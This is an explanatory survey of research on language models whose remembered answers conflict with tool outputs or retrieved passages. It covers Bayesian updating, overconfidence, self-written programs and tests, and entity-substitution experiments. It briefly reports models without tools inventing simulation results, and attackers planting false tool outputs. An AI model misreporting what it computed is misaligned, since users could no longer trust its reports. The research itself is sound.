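# Conflicts between language models' prior knowledge and what tool outputs show

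## What a conflict between prior knowledge and a tool output is

A language model that can run programs or search the web can draw on both what it learned in training and what a tool returns, and the two can disagree. Suppose a user asks a model how many prime numbers lie below 1,000. Without tools, the model would answer 168. It writes a short program to check, and the program prints 169. At least one of these numbers is wrong, so the model must choose between them or investigate further. Here 168 is correct, and the program has mistakenly counted 1 as a prime. But the printed output doesn't reveal the bug, and on another question the model's recollection could just as easily be wrong.

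### How the two sources meet

A language model is a network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Facts that recur in the text affect the weights because they help with prediction. The network stores such a fact only as a tendency to produce certain tokens after certain others, so there is no table in which someone could look up the fact or check the date it was entered.

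Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone. It is patchy, and *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that models memorize only a small portion of their training data. It also goes out of date, since the weights normally stay fixed after training.

An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it work in steps and use tools. The model cannot run a program by itself, so it writes the name of a tool and the input for it (here, the code that counts primes) in an agreed format. The surrounding software, called the harness, recognizes the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This result, called the tool return, may be text, a number or an image.

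The model then continues generating with the tool's output in its context. The "169" enters the network as input tokens, just as the user's question did, and doesn't change the weights. The model therefore still has a tendency to answer 168, and the next tokens depend on both that tendency and the "169".

### Finding out what the model would have answered

A researcher who claims that a tool output contradicted a model's knowledge must first establish the model's prior answer, which is the answer it gives, or would give, before it sees the evidence. The basic method is to ask a closed-book question, with no documents or tools. Xie and colleagues asked for an answer and the background that supports it. They discarded replies of "unknown" but kept wrong answers, because a wrong answer also comes from the model's weights. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places, GPT-4 answered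 50.8% correctly and 48.7% wrongly.

A single answer may be little more than a guess, so Xie and colleagues gave each model the background text it had written as evidence and asked the question again. Vicuna-33B, a small open model of the time, changed its answer on 16.6% of the PopQA questions, and Llama2-70B on 2.3%. The researchers dropped these questions because they judged that the model's belief was not firm.

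Another method is to ask the same question several times. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran each question three times without tools and counted the model as able to answer it if at least two responses were correct. This test is fairly lenient. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each run, the question passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so a question the model gets right only half the time still passes half the time.

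Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, compared two ways of asking. They put each question once in free form and once as multiple choice, and sorted the results into four levels:

- Level 0: the model gives no answer in either form.
- Level 1: it answers only the free-form question.
- Level 2: the two answers differ, or the free-form answer is not among the listed options.
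- Level 3: the two answers agree and are among the options.

The controlled experiment used only Level 3 questions, because at lower levels it is unclear which answer the agent would start from. GPT-5 reached Level 3 on 50 of 100 questions and Qwen3.5-9B on 22 of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached it on none of 500, so it was left out of that part of the study.

For harder research tasks, the same team asked each model for a closed-book answer and then whether it stood by that answer. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, GPT-5 answered 1,223 of 1,266 questions but stood by only 58 of its answers. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a much smaller model, stood by 955 of its 1,050 answers, and 940 of those 955 were wrong.

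The second model's confidence is hard to interpret. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) caution that yes/no checks invite sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the user says. Their stricter test requires the model to give the same answer across several paraphrases of the question and to reject the competing answer. They describe the beliefs that pass as a conservative lower bound. Experiments that use such a filter describe only firm beliefs, but an agent at work will also encounter tool outputs that contradict weak ones.

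### Two errors

Once the prior answer is known, a question with a single correct answer falls into one of four cases.

| | Tool return is correct | Tool return is false |
|---|---|---|
| Prior answer is correct | The two agree | Conflict: adopting the return is a wrong acceptance |
| Prior answer is false | Conflict: keeping the prior answer is a wrong rejection | Neither is correct, whether or not they agree |

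In the prime-number example, an agent that reports 169 makes a wrong acceptance because it gives up a correct prior answer for a false output. It would make a wrong rejection if it recalled 169, ran a sound program that printed 168, and still reported 169. Papers also call wrong acceptance context bias or tool bias, and wrong rejection prior bias or memory bias. In the bottom-right case, choosing between the two numbers cannot help, so the agent needs another source, such as a second program written in a different way.

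Yang and colleagues measure acceptance with two rates. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which planted false content returned by a tool appears in the final answer. A high adoption rate does not prove that a model trusts its tools too much, because tools are meant to supply what the model lacks. The override rate is more informative because it is the adoption rate on only those items that the model answers correctly without a tool.

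A fixed rule about which source to trust prevents only one of the two errors. An agent that always trusts the tool never rejects a correct result, but it passes on every false one. If it always trusts itself, it resists every false result but gains nothing from the correct ones.

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), traces these conflicts to two causes. Either the world has changed since training and the newer text is right, or someone has put false information into the text and the model's older knowledge is right. A search result that names an unexpected head of government could have either cause. Xu and colleagues observe that many proposed remedies have opposite aims because they do not distinguish the two causes, and they consider trusting either source uncritically undesirable.

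How badly each rule fails depends on the model. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) compared models' answers from memory with their answers from tools on mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. When GPT-4o's two answers differed, the tool-based answer was correct in about half of the cases and the remembered one in about a fifth. In the rest, both were wrong. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, the tool-based answer was correct in only about 7% of conflicts and the remembered one in 44%. A better policy would weigh how often the tool errs against how confident the model is in its remembered answer, and Bayes' rule gives the exact calculation.

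Which source a model should use also depends on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze point out that some tasks require only what a passage states, some only background knowledge, and some both. A user who wants a summary of a mistaken article should get the article's claims, and a model that quietly corrects them fails at the task, even though its facts are more accurate.

### Neighboring kinds of conflict

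Xu and colleagues divide knowledge conflicts into three types. One of them, the context-memory conflict, is a disagreement between the model's input and its parametric knowledge. They use "context" to mean user prompts, earlier dialogue, retrieved documents and tool outputs, so the prime-number case is a context-memory conflict.

An inter-context conflict is a disagreement between two pieces of the input. If an agent runs two programs and one prints 168 and the other 169, the outputs conflict regardless of the model's prior knowledge. The term "memory" can be confusing here, because developers also use it for notes that an agent keeps between sessions. The model receives these notes as text in its input, so a conflict between them and another document is an inter-context conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the survey's scheme in this way to conflicts between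 an agent's stored memory and its "skills", which are stored procedures.

Intra-memory conflict occurs within the model's weights, as when the model answers 168 to one phrasing of the question and 169 to another. Xu and colleagues attribute it to inconsistent training data, the way the software picks tokens from the model's predictions, and later edits to the weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) distinguishes it from context-memory conflict because a researcher can partly control the latter by changing the context. For the study of tools, intra-memory conflict is mostly a nuisance, because a model that gives different answers to different phrasings has no single prior answer for a tool output to contradict. The consistency checks described above exist largely to remove such questions.

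### A formal definition and its limits

Cheng and colleagues define a tool-memory conflict as

f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

where *f* is the model, *q* the question and *T* the set of tools. In words, the model's answer without tools differs from its answer with them. To test for this, they prompted each model twice, once with an instruction to use only its internal memory and once to use only external tools, and excluded responses that did not comply.

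The right-hand side of the formula is the model's answer after using the tools, not the tool's output. That answer can be wrong because the model picked an unsuitable tool, passed it the wrong input or misread the result. Cheng and colleagues list incorrect tool use among the causes of conflict. In the prime-number example, the model knew the answer but wrote a faulty program, which the interpreter ran correctly. The formula still counts this as a conflict between memory and tool. Such mistakes may partly explain the low success rate of QwQ's tool-based answers, so that rate is weak evidence about the quality of the tools.

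The formula can also miss a conflict. Suppose a tool returns a correct number, but the model ignores it and repeats its incorrect prior answer. Then f(q) and f(q; T) are equal, so the formula registers no conflict, although this is a wrong rejection. The instruction to use only tools partly guards against this. A more direct definition would compare f(q) with the answer that the return supports. Yang and colleagues come close to this in their experiments. They take a genuine return and alter only the part that bears on the answer, so they know exactly which answer the return supports.

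Cheng and colleagues also argue that tool-memory conflict is a new type, separate from context-memory conflict, because tool outputs bypass the network's attention mechanism (the part that relates tokens in the input to one another) unless something feeds them back in. In an agent, the harness does this, so the survey's broader category fits agents better. A model may still treat tool outputs differently from other text.

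### Kinds of evidence

If they assume how often a tool errs, researchers can use theory to work out how far its output should change a model's belief. This gives them a standard for judging models, but it doesn't show how models actually behave.

In controlled experiments, researchers insert a contradiction and keep the rest of the task fixed, so they can attribute changes in the model's behavior to the contradiction. But they also choose how often the tool is wrong and how plausible its errors look, so the rate at which models adopt false outputs in an experiment is not an estimate of how often agents pass them on in ordinary use. Results also don't always carry over from one setting to another. When Yang and colleagues gave six models false program outputs through a tool call, the models adopted 40.2% of them, compared with 1.8% when the same outputs appeared in a user message. For web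 search, the rates were close, at 75.4% through a tool call and 77.4% in a user message. The conditions also differed in whether the model had tools available, so the wording of the message may not explain the whole gap.

Simulations, such as a customer-service desk with an artificial customer, add a longer exchange and consequences for wrong actions, but the customer behaves as its designers specified. Records of agent runs, or trajectories, contain the reasoning, tool calls, returns and messages of a whole task. They can show at which step an agent dropped a correct result, but they are weaker evidence about causes. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found that one agent built on Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.0% on BrowseComp questions where it held a firm false belief and 3.0% on the comparison questions. The two groups contained different questions, so the higher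 score may reflect easier questions rather than a benefit from false beliefs.

Researchers who study a network's internals look for the place where the two answers compete, and they can alter activity there to test whether it affects the output. This requires access to the weights, which developers of the leading commercial models seldom grant. Case reports from released systems show that a failure has happened outside the laboratory, but not how common it is. Trials of remedies need to include both false and correct tool outputs, because an agent that has learned to distrust every tool will do very well on the false ones, and only tests with correct ones will reveal the problem.

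## How far an observation should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, specifies how much a tool's output should change a model's belief. The change depends on how sure the model was beforehand, how often the tool is right, and how likely the tool is to return that particular value when it is wrong.

### The calculation

Suppose a model considers answer A very likely and answer B unlikely, and a tool then reports B. Let *r* be the probability that the tool reports the correct answer, and let *q* be the probability that an error, when the tool makes one, lands on B. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

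P(B | report) / P(A | report) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [r / ((1 − r) × q)]

The left side is the odds of B against A after the report, and P(B) / P(A) is the odds before it. The last fraction is the probability that the tool reports B if B is true, divided by the probability that it reports B if A is true. The first probability is r. The second is (1 − r)q, because the tool must make an error, which has probability 1 − r, and the erroneous report must be B, which has probability q given an error.

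Now suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.01, and the tool is right 98% of the time. The table leaves out the other answers, which share the remaining 0.04.

| | Errors scatter (q = 0.1) | Errors always land on B (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of B: 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Weight of A: 0.95 × 0.02 × q | 0.0019 | 0.019 |
| Probability of B | about 84% | about 34% |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns, but the model should switch to B in the first and keep A in the second. The better choice changes when q is about 0.52.

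A high q is typical of systematic errors. In the prime-number example, the faulty program prints 169 on every run, and so would any other program with the same bug. The value is also believable because it is close to the right one. A more believable B has a higher P(B), which favors switching, but if errors also produce it more often, the higher q works against switching. If one value is ten times as plausible as another and errors produce it ten times as often, the two effects cancel. A believable wrong value is therefore weaker evidence than its believability suggests. This matters in practice because tools can return plausible but incorrect outputs, as Yang and colleagues point out.

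The French mathematician Laplace made the same argument about witnesses in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). In his example, a witness who normally tells the truth nine times in ten announces that someone has drawn number 79 from an urn, but he stands to gain from saying so. Laplace calculated that the probability of 79 is then at most 10/121, or about 8%. He also noted that if the urn holds only two numbers and the witness is truthful four times in ten, his announcement makes the number he names less likely. In the formula above, r is 0.4 and q is 1, so the probability falls from 50% to 40%.

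### Overconfidence in the prior answer

The calculation assumed that the model's 0.95 was accurate. Suppose instead that the model is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 0.95. If the other answers share the remaining 40% in the same proportions as before, B's prior probability rises from 0.01 to 0.08. Even with a systematic error (q = 1), B is now about 87% likely instead of 34%, so the model should switch to B.

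Models can be much further off than this. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-4o for answers and confidence levels on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without giving it any supporting evidence. Its stated confidence averaged 92%, but only 24% of its answers were correct. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones do far better on such problems, but the example shows why a developer should compare a model's stated confidence with its past accuracy before using that confidence as a prior.

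*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents with web search were more overconfident than models answering directly, whereas code interpreters reduced overconfidence. The proposed explanation is that search results are noisy and ambiguous, while running code gives definite feedback.

### Programs that repeat the model's own mistake

A program's output is only as reliable as the program, and in many agents the model writes the program itself. If the model has misunderstood the question, its program may contain the same misunderstanding and print the same wrong answer, which then looks like confirmation.

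Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, so the odds are 9 to 1, and its program prints the same answer. Assume for simplicity that the program always prints this answer when the answer is right. If the program would print it only 1% of the time when the answer is wrong, the odds rise to 900 to 1. If the program repeats the model's mistakes half the time, the odds rise only to 18 to 1, and if it always repeats them, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

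Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, deliberately produced the extreme case. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to read "at most n" as "fewer than n", then had it write specifications and programs that count the numbers in a list. On all 431 tasks they could check, running the program gave the count that matched the misreading. They acknowledge that this was close to guaranteed because the fine-tuning examples included programs with that mistake.

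Running code did help with false beliefs about code itself. The original model often assumed that Python rounds 54.5 up to 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number, in this case to 54. Two beliefs of this kind appeared in 61% and 41% of the model's samples on test items, and training on the outputs of executed programs reduced those rates to between 4% and 19%. An interpreter's output is thus good evidence of what a program does, but it contains no information about what the user wanted the program to do.

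A program from a different source worked better for the misreading. Chauhan and colleagues had the original model, which did not share the misreading, write a program for each specification. After three rounds of training on those outputs, the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer in 23–58% of samples, up from 3–5%.

Tests have the same weakness when the model that wrote the code also writes the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests. They kept only faults that were fairly hard to expose. Tests written from the task description, before any code, caught about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

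The main problem with tests that models write for their own code seems to be the expected outputs. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' solutions scored up to 40% higher on test cases the models wrote than on the official ones. When a model supplied only random inputs and a correct reference solution supplied the outputs, solutions scored at most 5% higher. Some solutions still failed the models' own tests, so such tests catch some errors.

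### Unequal costs

Even a perfectly calculated probability doesn't settle what an agent should do, because wrong acceptance and wrong rejection can have different costs. Let a wrong rejection cost *k* times as much as a wrong acceptance. Keeping A then has an expected cost of k × P(B), and adopting B has an expected cost of 1 − P(B). Adopting B is cheaper when

P(B) > 1 / (1 + k)

If acting on a false report would be as harmful as ignoring a true one, the threshold for acting on a report is a 50% probability that it is true. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that it believes nobody uses, and a tool reports that the folder is in use. If deleting a folder that people need would be 19 times as harmful as keeping an unneeded one, the threshold is 5%. If the report is 34% likely to be true, the agent should keep the folder, even though the report is probably false. Now suppose a tool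 returns a new bank account number for a supplier. If misdirecting a payment would be nine times as harmful as delaying it, the threshold is 90%, and the agent should not send the money if the number is only 84% likely to be correct.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models apply such thresholds. They presented equivalent decisions in three ways: as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two errors, and as a bet. They used each model's choices to estimate the probability at which it switched. The strongest of three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds. The weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording, and models often switched only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet.

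An agent can often also check again. This is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the agent's action and the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking.

### How models' confidence responds to evidence

Kim and colleagues tested the direction of belief changes. Under Bayes' rule, supporting evidence should raise confidence in an answer, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. They took questions with supporting passages from science, trivia and mathematics datasets, altered the passages in several ways, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o for an answer and a confidence level. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

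| Evidence in the prompt | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Original supporting passage | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| About half of the passage | 0.948 | 0.820 |
| Passage plus some contradicting sentences | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Passage for a different question | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Correct answer reached by guesswork or bad reasoning | 0.902 | 0.880 |

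Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should. Irrelevant passages should have had no effect, but they lowered confidence, although passages from a different field lowered it less than passages from the same field.

GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly when it was given conflicting evidence, but GPT-3.5-turbo's did not. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. On the science questions, its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.18 with no evidence to 0.30 with conflicting evidence.

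Each confidence level in these figures refers to whichever answer the model gave, so the figures are not a clean test of Bayes' rule. If a model switches from A to B after reading a false passage, its confidence in B may reasonably be higher than its earlier confidence in A. The drop in accuracy shows that the passages did harm, but the confidence figures alone can't show whether the model gave the passages too much weight.

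In a second experiment, every passage contained the correct answer, but the passages varied in quality, such as whether they came from a reputable source or an anonymous post. Better evidence raised the models' stated confidence but didn't reliably raise their accuracy, and the more reputable and more detailed passages sometimes lowered accuracy. Better evidence didn't raise confidence when the researchers measured it by the probabilities the models assigned to their output tokens.

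More recent work can measure the size of the change as well as its direction. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds of fictional proteins and put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, so that Bayes' rule gave an exact answer. Models' updates were far from correct without a reasoning phase, but recent models came close to the exact answer when they had one. In a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly without tools, and models without tools sometimes reported made-up simulation results. With a Python interpreter, Gemini performed about as well as the ideal calculation. Current models can do the arithmetic, at least when someone supplies the equivalents of r and q.

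Models may give new data too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a test based on the fact that a rational agent cannot predict which way its own beliefs will change, because if it could, it should already have changed them. A second model read the reasoning of models searching for the best biochemical candidates and estimated their beliefs at each step. The beliefs changed most at the first step, when the first data replaced most of the prior belief. Later changes were better calibrated. The method depends on how accurately the second model estimated those beliefs.

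### Reliance on imperfect partners

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) studies what models do with such beliefs. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with fallible partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result or pay for a backup. The prompt gives the costs and the rules governing each partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the cheapest action at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5–81.5%.

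To test whether reliance follows a partner's performance, Chu and Huang also built 36 pairs of situations that differed in the evidence or rules about the partner. The best action differed in 31 pairs and stayed the same in 5. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its action as expected in all 36 pairs, but both of its choices were optimal in only 86.1% of them. In one case, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a success and move to a performance-based contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose the performance-based contract after the success and a more protective guaranteed contract after the failure. Both models adjusted in the right direction but chose too much protection each time.

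The models also tested too often. In 32 scenarios, the best first step was not to test, but Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs, so they would not have helped even if they had been free. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 scenarios.

Giving the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios did not solve the problem. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, which shows that knowing a source's reliability is not enough to use the source well. The study simulated the partners and gave the models no real tools, so it provides little evidence about how well an agent can estimate the reliability of an actual search engine.

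### Disputes over the standard

Some philosophers doubt that language models have the kind of beliefs that Bayes' rule describes. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that the probabilities a next-word predictor gives must be incoherent, so a model that bet on them could be offered a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets that together always pay exactly 1. By contrast, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others.

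A related claim is that models already perform Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in a prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the best-known mathematical result of this kind is about an idealized predictor trained on a particular type of data and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts.

Experiments suggest that models' incoherence depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. When Filbry and colleagues asked related forecasting questions in separate chats, most model and question types produced exploitable answers in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Smolin and Wilder also found that, for capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted responses to many questions about the same case. The Bayesian standard is therefore a reasonable approximation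 for strong models within one conversation, although these results don't refute Goldstein's argument about what is possible in principle.

Researchers usually find a model's prior answer by asking for it in a separate session. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each run. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. The probability a researcher records beforehand may therefore differ from the one the agent would give when the tool output arrives.

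The tool's side of the formula is often harder to estimate. Developers can estimate r by testing a tool on questions with known answers, but estimating q requires a record of which wrong values the tool produces, and an attacker who plants a false result can choose the value. Both numbers also vary with the question. A search engine that is almost always right about national capitals may be unreliable on last week's news, so a single r for web search would be too low for capitals and too high for recent news.

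## Experiments that put a contradicting passage in the prompt

The simplest way to see which source a model follows is to put a contradicting passage in its prompt. Researchers find a question that the model answers correctly, take a passage that supports the answer, and replace the answer in the passage with a different one. They then ask the question again with the altered passage in the prompt. The experiment needs no tools, and researchers were using it before tool-using agents were common.

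### Entity substitution

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) established the approach used in these experiments in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the supporting passage describes the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, the model still answered "Germany".

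They call this kind of edit entity substitution. Their software picked out questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or location, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage. In the main version, the replacement was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. Human graders found 84% of these replacements grammatical in their passages, compared with 98% of the original answers.

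The models were versions of T5, an early Google language model, which the researchers trained further on question-answering datasets such as Natural Questions. During this training, each question came with one passage that a search system had retrieved. For the test, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. Their measure, the memorization ratio, is

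M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute.

The memorization ratio ignores answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and these were common. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, cite one result from the study in which the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47%. The ratio is therefore 17/64, or about 27%, but it leaves out the other 36% of answers. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers and found that the model had made up nearly half of them. For example, an edit that gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" made the model abandon the correct answer, but it answered "the oiled bird" instead of "Chile".

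Longpre and colleagues counted the original answer as a failure because they wanted systems that follow the retrieved text and so keep up with a changing world. But the original answer, "Germany", is true, so a model that follows the altered passage and answers "Taiwan" wrongly accepts a false claim. A high memorization ratio in this experiment therefore means a model is hard to mislead.

The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. On training-set questions, it rose with model size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters (adjustable weights) to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It also rose when the replacement answer was obvious nonsense. When the researchers replaced a date or number in the passage for a training-set question with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time.

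The 1.5% may not show that the model readily gave up its knowledge, because it may never have known the answers. The researchers had checked that it could answer when given the original passage, but that passage contains the answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for questions with very low ratios. Later studies avoid the problem by first asking the question without any passage.

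### Why better retrieval in training changed the result

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that can read up to 100 passages at once. When they replaced the answer in every retrieved passage, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was only 3.6%. The table shows their results for different numbers of passages, with the earlier result in the top row.

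| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Retrieved passages include the answer | Original answer | Substitute | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Longpre and colleagues) | 1 | not given | 17% | 47% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 72.9% | 3.0% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 83.1% | 1.2% | 70.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 88.7% | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |

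The drop probably comes from how often the passages contained the answer during training. The amount of evidence in the test does not explain it, because a model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of 1.5% even when it was given a single altered passage. Copying works when the training passages nearly always contain the answer, but when they often lack it, the network can reduce its errors only by memorizing answers, so it learns to rely on memory. In terms of Bayes' rule, a network trained on passages that often lack the answer behaves as if its source had a low r.

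Longpre and colleagues had found the same relationship. They always trained with one passage, and memorization ratios rose when they lowered its quality by using lower-ranked search results. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. The two studies' findings therefore differ less than their headline figures do. Some of the remaining gap comes from other differences in setup, since Chen and colleagues used another version of Natural Questions and got 14.1% with a single passage.

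*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) explains the difference by the amount of evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the rows for models tested on one passage. It also reports that Longpre's models kept their prior answers in 47% of cases, but in the result that Chen and colleagues cite, 47% is the share that followed the passage.

Chen and colleagues then altered only some of the passages, so that the passages contradicted each other. In that case, the models preferred the answer that matched their parametric knowledge.

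### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie and colleagues suspected that models kept their original answers because the edited passages made little sense. In one example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produced a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the rest of the passage supports.

For comparison, the researchers chose an answer that contradicted the model's own and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting it. They had kept questions that the model got wrong, so the new answer was sometimes correct. One such passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace there and the official government website. Another model checked that each passage supported its answer. The tested models then chose among their prior answer, the new answer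 and "uncertain".

The models mostly kept their prior answers when shown the crude substitutions and gave them up when shown the fluent passages. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model resisted a fluent passage. Most involved common knowledge that is hard to override, or passages that did not contradict the prior answer directly enough.

Xie and colleagues also showed models evidence for both answers. The passage supporting the prior answer was usually the background text the model had written when it first answered. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for different mixtures of evidence.

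| Model | 0 of 2 passages support the prior answer | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 87.7% |

Not all of the figures support Xie and colleagues' description of this as confirmation bias. Even an unbiased reader would return to its prior answer more often after seeing a passage that supports that answer, so ChatGPT's rise from 3.7% to 43.0% isn't evidence of bias. A ratio above 50% with one passage on each side isn't necessarily a mistake either. If two equally reliable passages disagree, they cancel out, and Bayes' rule leaves the model with its prior answer. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% on questions about the most popular subjects, where its memory may well have been more accurate. GPT-4's own background text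 may also have been more convincing than the opposing passage, which ChatGPT wrote.

Two other results are harder to justify. When the researchers gave the models two passages on each side instead of one, ChatGPT's ratio rose from 43.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4's from 65.4% to 75.4%. If the additional passages were equally good, they should have canceled out too. The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama2-7B kept its prior answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage did, while GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points.

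A model may also follow a passage for reasons other than its persuasiveness. Given only one irrelevant passage, Llama2-7B chose an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time, while ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time.

### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

The substitution experiments tested whether a false passage could displace a correct answer, and Xie and colleagues mixed such cases with ones where the model's prior answer was wrong. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested only whether models wrongly reject correct documents. They asked models questions from six datasets without documents and kept the ones the models got wrong. They removed cases where the document did not contradict the model's answer, then asked the remaining questions again with the real document, which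 always contained the correct answer.

With the documents in the prompt, the models seldom repeated their mistakes. Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 0.4–3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Mixtral-8x7B in 0.1–6.2%. On average, both models gave the correct answer about 77% of the time and a new wrong answer about 21% of the time.

When models did keep a wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, one question asks who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The model's prior answer was Beyoncé, and it kept that answer even though the document names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama2-7B, the wrong prior answer appeared in 5–28% of all documents but in 32–88% of those where the model failed to change its answer. Having the wrong answer in the document raised the chance of failure by 4 to 11 percentage points.

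Documents that mention several possible answers may be harder to read, so the researchers also tried editing the documents. When they masked a model's wrong answer, the model kept it slightly less often, by at most 1.8 points. Accuracy generally didn't improve, because the models tended to make a different mistake instead. Adding the model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text", had a larger effect. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.5% of cases, up from 1.4%, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 70.1%.

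This matters for search results, which often mention an outdated or mistaken answer alongside the right one. A page that announces a new chief executive, for example, will usually name the old one. However, Kortukov and colleagues studied fairly small models and gave them a single relevant document every time, so they measured their low rates of wrong rejection only in cases where retrieval had already succeeded.

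### Results on newer models

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) reused Xie's questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and recorded the models' reasoning as well as their answers. They kept only questions that all five models could answer correctly without the false passage. They then added the passage and asked for a short justification and a multiple-choice answer.

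The models adopted the passage's answer in most cases, so the older finding that models tend to accept fluent counter-evidence still holds for models that reason before they answer. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their correct answers most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models.

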